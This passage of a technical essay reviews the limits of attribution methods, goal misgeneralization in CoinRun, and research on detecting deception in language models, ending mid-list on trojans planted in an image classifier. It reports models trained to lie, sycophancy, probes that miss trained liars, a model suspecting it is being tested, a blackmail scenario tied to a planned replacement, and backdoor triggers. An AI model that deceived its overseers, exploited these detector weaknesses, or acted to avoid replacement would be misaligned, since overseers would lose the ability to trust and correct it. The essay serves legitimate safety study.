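Newer methods reduce the computation needed by assuming that few interactions matter. One hundred words contain about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the influential groups without listing every group, and can handle inputs with over 1,000 features, but it can fail if the model's output depends on many interactions at once. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs of a language model to explain one input of 100 features in terms of groups of up to five. The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many. It relies on a pattern found in two tasks, where the smaller groups inside an influential group were also influential over 80% of the time.

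These methods predict behaviour better than single-feature scores. Butler and colleagues tested each explanation on 1,000 fresh copies of the same input with random parts masked, and their method's explanations predicted the outputs more accurately than the best single-feature formula. On a similar test in the SPEX experiments, SHAP's scores, read as an additive formula, predicted the outputs worse than a constant would have. But all these copies are the original text with words missing, so masking cannot show what the model would do if someone added a sentence, such as the trigger phrase of a trojan.

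### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs like the AND and OR models exist for any complete and linear attribution method, in any reasonably flexible class of models.

They treat the auditor as someone testing a hypothesis. She has a question about counterfactual behaviour near one input, such as whether a small rise in an applicant's income would raise or lower his credit score. Call "it would raise it" $H_0$ and "it would lower it" $H_1$. The auditor sees the attribution scores and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers measure the rule:

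$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0} P(\text{answer } H_0), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} P(\text{answer } H_1)$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all the models in question, so each number is the rule's success rate on the model it handles worst. An auditor who ignores the scores and answers $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores does better:

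$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The result requires two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine one behaviour inside that neighbourhood with another outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

A small example contains the main idea. Let the applicant's income be 5 in some unit, let the question concern incomes between 4 and 6, and let the baseline be an income of 0. Here are the credit scores from two models that use only income:

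| Income | 0 (baseline) | 4 | 5 (the applicant) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Falling model | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Each model joins its points with straight lines, so a network with two ReLU units can compute either one. By completeness, the score for income is the output at 5 minus the output at 0, which is 3 in both models. Yet a rise in income helps the applicant under the first model and hurts him under the second. Because the scores are the same, any rule that uses them must return $H_1$ with the same probability $q$ for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$, which gives the bound.

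The same construction works for any score. For example, lowering both models' output at the baseline to −2 while leaving the outputs between 4 and 6 unchanged raises the score from 3 to 7. The construction also works for sums of many one-feature functions, because linearity allows each feature's score to be set separately. The auditor can therefore see any set of scores alongside either kind of local behaviour.

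The first assumption is essential, because with a baseline of 4.5, inside the neighbourhood, the score would be +0.5 for the rising model and −0.5 for the falling one. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives a related positive result for medical models. It treats the Integrated Gradients scores measured from a true counterfactual of the patient's data as ideal, and shows that a baseline closer to that counterfactual gives a smaller upper bound on the error. The result requires gradients that are bounded and change at a bounded rate. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular case.

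The theorem applies to the score at one input. An auditor who also had the scores at incomes of 4 and 6 could tell the two models apart, because the scores at 4, 5 and 6 are 2, 3 and 4 for the rising model and 4, 3 and 2 for the falling one. But each score is the model's output minus a constant, so she would learn as much from the outputs.

### Gradients and small changes

The plain gradient isn't complete, and it gives the right answer in the example, +1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one. A nonzero gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes, because it measures the output's rate of change at the input.

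How small the change must be depends on how sharply the function bends. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of input, then moving the input a distance $h$ in the direction of the slope's sign is sure to raise the output as long as $h < 2|f'(x)|/\beta$. With a slope of 0.1 and $\beta = 10$, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.02. An auditor rarely knows $\beta$ for a neural network, and the changes she cares about, such as a different job or a reworded request, are seldom tiny.

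Complete methods can mislead even on very simple functions. Take $f(x) = x^2$ with a baseline that is −2 half the time and 2 the other half. The average baseline output is 4, so the score at $x$ is $x^2 - 4$. The score is −3 at both 1 and −1, which wrongly suggests that raising $x$ slightly would lower the output at 1, though it is right about −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of polynomials and a baseline that averages zero, the score's sign is misleading at least a quarter of the time.

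### How ordinary networks fare

One objection to the theorem is that it describes the worst case. Both the rising and falling models exist, but training may never produce anything like the second. A method that fails on contrived models can still be useful on real ones, just as statisticians use many procedures that someone could deliberately defeat.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with experiments on networks that were not designed to mislead. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME to answer questions about 20 test examples. One task was recourse, which means telling a person how to change a feature to get a better outcome. The other was to identify spurious features by testing whether the output depends on a feature that should not matter. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better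 than random guessing. The three more local methods sometimes did better but were also unreliable. These results considerably weaken the objection for tabular questions of this kind, but they do not measure how often the methods fail on large language models.

Günther and colleagues have since compared whole sets of functions instead of picking out a worst pair. They start with the set of functions the auditor considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then narrow these to the ones that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less flexible. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best function in a set can match labels assigned by coin flips.

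SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can match any random labels elsewhere, using regions too small to disturb either quantity. The gradient also fails the test for the class of all differentiable functions. Both results hold for any number of exactly computed explanations.

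The same work also shows that SHAP is informative about trees with a known limit on depth, and that the gradient is informative about functions whose slope is bounded and cannot change too fast. Training favours some functions over others, so an auditor who could establish such a limit for her network could learn something from its attributions. Günther and colleagues note that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist. However, their test only determines whether an attribution is informative, and an informative attribution could still provide very little information.

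They also show that explanations become more useful when they cover a region around the input. A developer might certify that the gradient changes by no more than a stated rate within a stated distance of the input, or supply the nearest input that gets a different decision, which guarantees that every closer input gets the same decision as the original. Practical software searches for a nearby input with a different decision but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest, so closer inputs might also get a different decision.

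Correlated features cause a different problem when a developer retrains a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if different training runs can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be true to each model, stable across runs, and free of ties. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable attributions. Their example is a lender whose model relies mainly on income after one training run and on the ratio of debt to income after another. The scores for each model may be correct, since the models differ, but the lender can't present one run's ranking as a lasting fact about its system. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients has both properties.

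Access to activations does not remove the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines features that researchers extract from activations with a sparse autoencoder. If the activations observed so far vary only in certain directions, they are consistent with every possible attribution value for a push in another direction, so a researcher has to test that push to learn its effect.

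### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same thing for inputs. Once the auditor has stated exactly what she wants to know, she can run the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They find that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more elaborate. One run at an income of 6 distinguishes the rising model, which outputs 6, from the falling one, which outputs 4.

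Testing a model on sampled inputs often takes about as much computation as an attribution. Integrated Gradients can take hundreds of gradient evaluations to explain one output. If an auditor runs the model on 300 inputs drawn at random from a stated population and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of that population. This holds regardless of the number of input features or the model's complexity.

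The guarantee covers only the population she sampled from, and a 1% rate may be far too high for a model that answers millions of requests. Random sampling will almost certainly miss rare triggers. Checking every combination is impractical in most cases, since eight features with ten settings each make 100 million inputs. Outsiders who want to check a company's explanations against its decisions face a similar problem. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves bounds on the number of queries they need, which can become impractically large when inputs have many features.

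Therefore, neither direct queries nor attribution covers inputs unlike those the auditor tried. The advantage of direct queries is that each result shows what the model did on a known input, whereas an attribution score may combine hundreds of such results into one number.

### The coin and the end of the level

A goal is a pattern across situations, so an auditor can't identify it from one output, and several goals may fit every output seen so far. A well-known example comes from the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle new levels. A character starts at the far left and must pass obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

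In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward on these levels, so training could not favour one over the other. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck on the way, because this agent still played skilfully but went to the wrong place.

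*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and showed how to prevent it. When the experimenters scattered the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. That small variation was enough to make the two goals require different behaviour during training.

Even a behavioural test can mislead if one reads only the total. In a later retest, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random placement, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way to the end. The total does not show that the standard agent ever pursued the coin, since its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference, and it was seen running straight past coins.

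The conditional version of SHAP would not have exposed the problem, because it can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the end of the level. Let $c$ be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and 0 otherwise, define $w$ the same way for the end of the level, and let the output be the tendency to move right. A coin-seeker computes $c$ and an end-seeker computes $w$, but in training $c$ and $w$ are always equal. Conditional SHAP averages only over situations that occur in the data, so if $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are equally common there, it gives both features ¼ at $(1, 1)$ for both agents.

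SHAP with the fixed baseline $(0, 0)$ can distinguish the two agents. It gives the coin-seeker scores of 1 and 0, and the end-seeker 0 and 1. It succeeds because it runs the agents at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where the coin and the end lie in different directions. An experimenter who watched the agents in those two situations would learn everything the scores contain, and more. For example, suppose a third agent moves right only when both the coin and the end are on that side, like the AND model, and a fourth moves right when either is, like the OR model. SHAP gives both agents scores of ½ and ½, but only the fourth moves right in those two situations.

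### When changing the input settles the question

Every method that alters inputs is a small experiment, which raises the question of when such an experiment is a proper test of a goal.

Changing the input can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different behaviour on the altered input. Suppose someone covers the coin with a grey patch, as LIME does with parts of an image, and the agent still runs right. It could be trying to reach the end of the level, or it could be looking for a coin where it has learned that coins usually are. Moving the coin to a ledge behind the agent is a much better test, because only an agent that seeks the coin should turn round.

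The altered input should also be one the model could plausibly meet, because its response to a grey patch may be weak evidence of what it does on real levels. Moving the coin produces an unfamiliar but playable level. This test is deliberately off-distribution, so it is suitable if the auditor wants to know about that kind of situation.

Finally, she has to watch the model for long enough. A score explains one output, such as a single jump, and both agents may jump over the same pit. She can see the difference over a whole level, when one of them stops at the coin. Even a few whole levels can mislead her, as the retest showed.

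When these conditions are met, perturbing the input is itself the behavioural test, and computing a score from it adds nothing essential. Attribution may still help earlier, by drawing attention to the wall and so suggesting a test that moves the coin. Somebody has to think of the rival goal before testing for it. With language models this is the harder part, because the possible aims are far more varied than two places in a level. Audits that search for a deliberately planted objective face the same difficulty.

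### What behaviour leaves open

Even if an auditor knew what a model would do in every possible situation, she would know its goal only in the sense of the outcome its behaviour tends towards. She would still not know its preferences, if "preferences" means what the model is trying to achieve, as distinct from how well it tries.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an agent's behaviour does not determine its preferences. They describe behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which ranks outcomes, and a planner, which turns that ranking into actions. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits a reward for reaching the end combined with a planner that always picks the best action. It fits equally well with a reward for staying away from the end and a planner that always picks the worst action, or with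 no preferences at all and a planner that just produces these movements. Each combination predicts the same action in every situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one. Choosing between them requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone doesn't supply those.

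For many safety purposes the ambiguity is harmless. An agent that runs past the coin will do so under any of the three descriptions, and an auditor who can predict that may not care which is correct. The ambiguity matters when a model does badly. If an agent keeps missing its target, the auditor's assumptions about its planning determine whether she diagnoses a lack of skill or a different aim, and the two diagnoses call for different repairs.

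## Why attributions cannot tell deception from error

A model that states a falsehood poses much the same problem as an agent that misses its target. It may have the facts wrong, or it may have them right and be misleading its listener. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from language models, includes lies that are worded exactly like honest answers. In one part, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, including some that researchers had shown they could answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) picks out the replies from Llama 3.3 70B that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." There were 78 lies and 112 honest answers among them.

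Deception is a mismatch between what a model represents and what it outputs, and an attribution explains only the output. Suppose two models give the same false answer, and the same outputs on every altered input that LIME or SHAP tries, but one represents the answer as true and the other as false. Both models get the same scores, because the formulas use their outputs and not their internal representations. Even methods such as DeepLIFT, which use internal quantities, don't show whether something inside the network contradicts the output.

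A lying model and a mistaken one often behave differently on at least some tasks, and auditors can look for those differences. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model says it has no information when asked directly, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. The auditor learns this by giving the model a second task, and could not have learned it from the attribution scores for the denial. A revealing second task does not always exist, because, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, different beliefs can produce identical behaviour.

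### A hint from the user

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct. The user adds "I think the answer is B", and the model answers B. Here is the model's probability of answering B when parts of the prompt are missing:

| Prompt | Probability of answering B |
|---|---|
| Neither question nor hint | 0.5 |
| Question only | 0.1 |
| Hint only | 0.9 |
| Question and hint | 0.9 |

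With the empty prompt as the baseline, SHAP gives the hint ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6. It gives the question ½(0.1 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = −0.2. The hint clearly mattered. But at least three kinds of model could produce these four outputs:

- A model that takes the user's word for it. After reading the hint it represents B as correct, so its answer is an honest mistake.
- A model that still represents A as correct, and says B so that the user will go on believing it. This is deception.
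- A model that has learned to repeat whichever letter the user names, and never works out the answer when there is a hint.

The scores are the same for all three. They are still evidence of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because they show that the user's opinion affected the answer. The table shows this more directly, since adding the hint raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.9. An auditor could repeat the comparison on many questions that the model gets right unaided, and count how often a wrong hint changes its answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say that developers can readily measure sycophancy from behaviour and probably reduce it by adjusting training. They are less hopeful about a model that detects that it is being tested and tries to defeat the measurement.

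A low attribution score on the hint is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may lie for reasons unrelated to the hint. Developers can also build models whose attributions look harmless.

To tell the three models apart, an auditor needs to know which answer the model represents as correct when it says B. Asking the model may not help, since a model that lies about the answer can also lie about which answer it represents as correct. The alternative is to read the representation from the activations.

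### Probes for deception

A linear probe is the simplest such readout. It takes the activations $h$ at one layer of the network, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples. A high $s$ counts as a sign of deception. The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025).

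*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train the probe. The experimenters take simple statements of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". They insert each one, word for word, as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The experimenters leave out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), where the statement turns out to be true or false, so that the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

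Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged their probe's score over a whole reply and compared the average with a threshold, set so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests exceeded it. They tested the probe in situations quite unlike its training data, including one where a model conceals insider trading from its manager. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

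A probe can rank replies well and still miss many lies at a usable threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered detection on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of falsifications at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. That probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by another model, Gemini, so its score reflects how GLM represents the text and can't show what Gemini represented while writing it.

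Even a 1% false positive rate is high if lies are rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2% of the deceptive replies while flagging 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million replies, it flags 732 deceptive ones and 9,990 honest ones, so about 93% of its alarms are false.

The false positives also raise doubts about what the probe has learned. Natarajan and colleagues report that such probes sometimes flag completely honest replies and often flag fiction and harmless role-play. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies above lies. Training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure instead raised this to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Picking the best instructions for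 each of ten datasets with hindsight raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the best single probe chosen in advance reached only 0.721.

### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, experimenters prompted a model to lie. Models that learned to lie during training are closer to what auditors fear, and probes do worse on them. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models, including the one that hides its knowledge of the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies. The median for the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained liars, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe also scored 0.5 on a model that was only instructed to hide the user's gender, so training doesn't fully explain the drop. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did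 you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that some of these failures come from the probe's training data. Truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complies had an AUROC near zero on deceptive models, which is much worse than guessing and means they almost always ranked true and false in the wrong order. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the same layer, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely, so the truth was still present in the activations. The first probes were reading something else, probably for a reason similar to the confusion between the coin and the end of the level. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe can learn to read either.

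Al Zami and colleagues took this approach to the denials in Liars' Bench, whose wording doesn't show whether they are lies. They had the AI assistant Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model under study could certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It may have picked up more than knowledge, because a text classifier could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time. Directions built from role-play as honest and deceptive characters mostly followed the wording of the reply. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of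 the six detectors in the main comparison caught even half the lies on any model.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended readout, developed at the AI company Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$, describing it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

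$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z)\bigr\|^2$$

The text is the only route from one to the other, so the verbaliser does well by writing down what the activation contains.

But the formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. So the researchers first trained both models on another model's guesses, based on the passages that the activations came from, about what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from producing gibberish. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Translating their descriptions into French made little difference to the reconstruction, which suggests that the information was in the meaning of the text rather than in a hidden code.

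Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude thought it was being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though Claude never said so in those runs. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

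Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether their measure moved when that belief should have. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

1. They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude voiced no awareness at all on 7 of those 10. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work it flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
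2. They altered Claude's activations, adding or subtracting a pattern associated with being told that it was under test. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
3. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together these are good evidence that the NLA was detecting something related to suspicion of a test, but they don't show how often Claude was suspicious. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly voiced suspicion, apparently because 50 points are a small sample of a very long reply.

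Although suspecting a test is not lying, in this case the model's activations represented a belief that its words did not express. An attribution for those words could at most have shown which parts of the scenario influenced them.

Another case from the same checks bears more directly on whether an answer is a lie or an error. The researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the network's internal features confirmed this. The descriptions contained references to deception only at the answer itself, not before it, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. Attribution scores showing that the sum mattered more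 than the tool's output would have been consistent with either explanation.

NLAs also produce false details. One NLA's explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. False claims about the model's beliefs are much harder to catch than false claims about the text. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more often true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They recommend confirming anything important by another method.

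### The shortage of certain lies

Testing any of these detectors requires examples that are definitely lies and examples that are definitely not. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples, for three reasons.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. Experimenters have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but it may simply be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Other cases may be role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if writing fiction. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to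 say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. The persuaded model in the hint example raises the same doubt, because its correct answer without the hint doesn't prove that it still represented A as correct after seeing the hint.

Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping only lies where the model's written reasoning stated the truth that its answer denied. This gives better labels, but it leaves out models that lie without writing down their reasoning, and it favours detectors that read the reasoning. As they point out, proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set built this way contains only lies that someone could detect. Labels in existing collections can also be wrong. When they had another model check one part of Liars' Bench,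 it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, argued in 2025 that interpretability, the study of models' internals, will not reliably find deceptive AI either. He was answering an argument he had once accepted, that safety depends on reading an AI's thoughts because a clever deceiver can say whatever its overseers want to hear but can't so easily fake what it thinks. Nanda replied that this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

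He gave several reasons for doubt. Networks spread a concept over many neurons, and current tools recover it incompletely. Researchers have no independent way to check whether they have understood a model correctly. A model seems to have a great many messy special cases alongside its tidy mechanisms, and deception might be among them. A capable model might also learn to arrange its activations to defeat the tools. Above all, finding a sign of deception is much easier than proving that there is none, since an auditor who has understood 99% of a network still can't rule out deception in the rest.

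Nanda was writing mainly about highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than people, and he allowed that large amounts of research by AI systems might change his assessment. He recommended combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways, for example by using a probe that takes few resources to decide which replies need a more intensive check. He did not conclude that interpretability is useless, and in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours he called himself "a big convert to probes".

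The results from 2026 largely support him. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the best detector was another language model rather than a probe. It read the tested model's reasoning and answers, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on models trained to lie, though the way the researchers had selected the lies gave it an advantage. They judged that current detectors could contribute to an audit alongside other methods, but could not justify a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a certain goal".

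But his objection doesn't make attribution a test for lies. When a probe is wrong about what a model represents, researchers can find out why and train a better one, as they did in the work with mixed contexts. A more accurate attribution method would still give the hint the same score of 0.6 in both the persuaded model and the deceiver.

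## Tests with planted faults and human users

Attributions may also be wrong about which inputs mattered, and for an ordinary network nobody can check. If an attribution map of a dog photograph highlights the ears and a person expected the nose, either the map or the person may be wrong.

Experimenters get round the lack of a known right answer by creating one. Some destroy what a network has learned and see whether its explanations change. Others train a network to follow a hidden rule, then see whether the explanations point to the rule or help people find it. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards.

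### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of the first kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. (A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture, with a score for each pixel.) They used Inception v3, a network trained on a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working down from the layer nearest the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

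When the network's weights were scrambled, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time they pass back through a ReLU, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did no better. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected their first claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant. Its map doesn't depend on the weights of the higher layers, but scrambling the lower ones does distort it. Even so, the map from a fully scrambled network looks much like the photograph.

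Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and when the ranking included signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stays visible because the formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, that factor is the photograph itself, so the photograph shows through whatever the gradient is. Someone who looked only at which pixels were bright could easily miss that the network had lost most of what it had learned.

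In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digit images and trained networks until they got over 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes, and the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit clearly.

Some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no network at all. To see how this can happen, take a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at a pixel $p$, away from the border, is

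$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{r} w_r\, a_{p+r}$$

where $r$ runs over the nine cells of the filter, and $a_{p+r}$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $p+r$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of even brightness the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern of ReLUs changes only near an edge, and so does the map. This holds even if the filter is random.

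### Disputes over the scrambling test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) also points out that a method can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks without being faulty. A picture of a digit, for example, contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too.

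Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network had to rely on a particular part of the image. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network covered both halves. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test, which checks whether a method's maps differ between trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

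Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a worse problem, which is that the test rewards noise. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that drew fresh speckle each time, without using the network, would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are also noisy, which may partly explain why they scored so well.

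Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when a network's top layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether trained or random, so the lake should score near zero before and after scrambling. When the researchers instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its ranking in the scrambling test.

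Researchers still use the test in 2026, but they take more care over how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of work by Binder and colleagues. The choice of measure can decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a vision transformer, the model's built-in explanation kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full scrambling, but only 10.9% of its most important patches were still among the most important, close to the 10% expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which tests a new method called SplitLRP, the maps were nearly identical on two measures (0.99 and 1.00) after the last three layers were scrambled, but their SSIM was only about 0.5.

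Sarpong and Commey describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, and the XOR argument shows how far it falls short. Scrambling the weights changes a network's outputs as well as its workings, so the gradient can pass the test by responding to the change in outputs and still be unable to distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

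A harder test gives the method something to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They did it by continuing the network's training on ImageNet with a few altered examples. There were four trojans of each of three types:

- **Patches.** A smiley pasted anywhere in a photograph makes the network answer "bullfrog". This worked on 95.8% of test images.
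- **Styles.** Repainting the whole photograph in the texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream", which worked every time.
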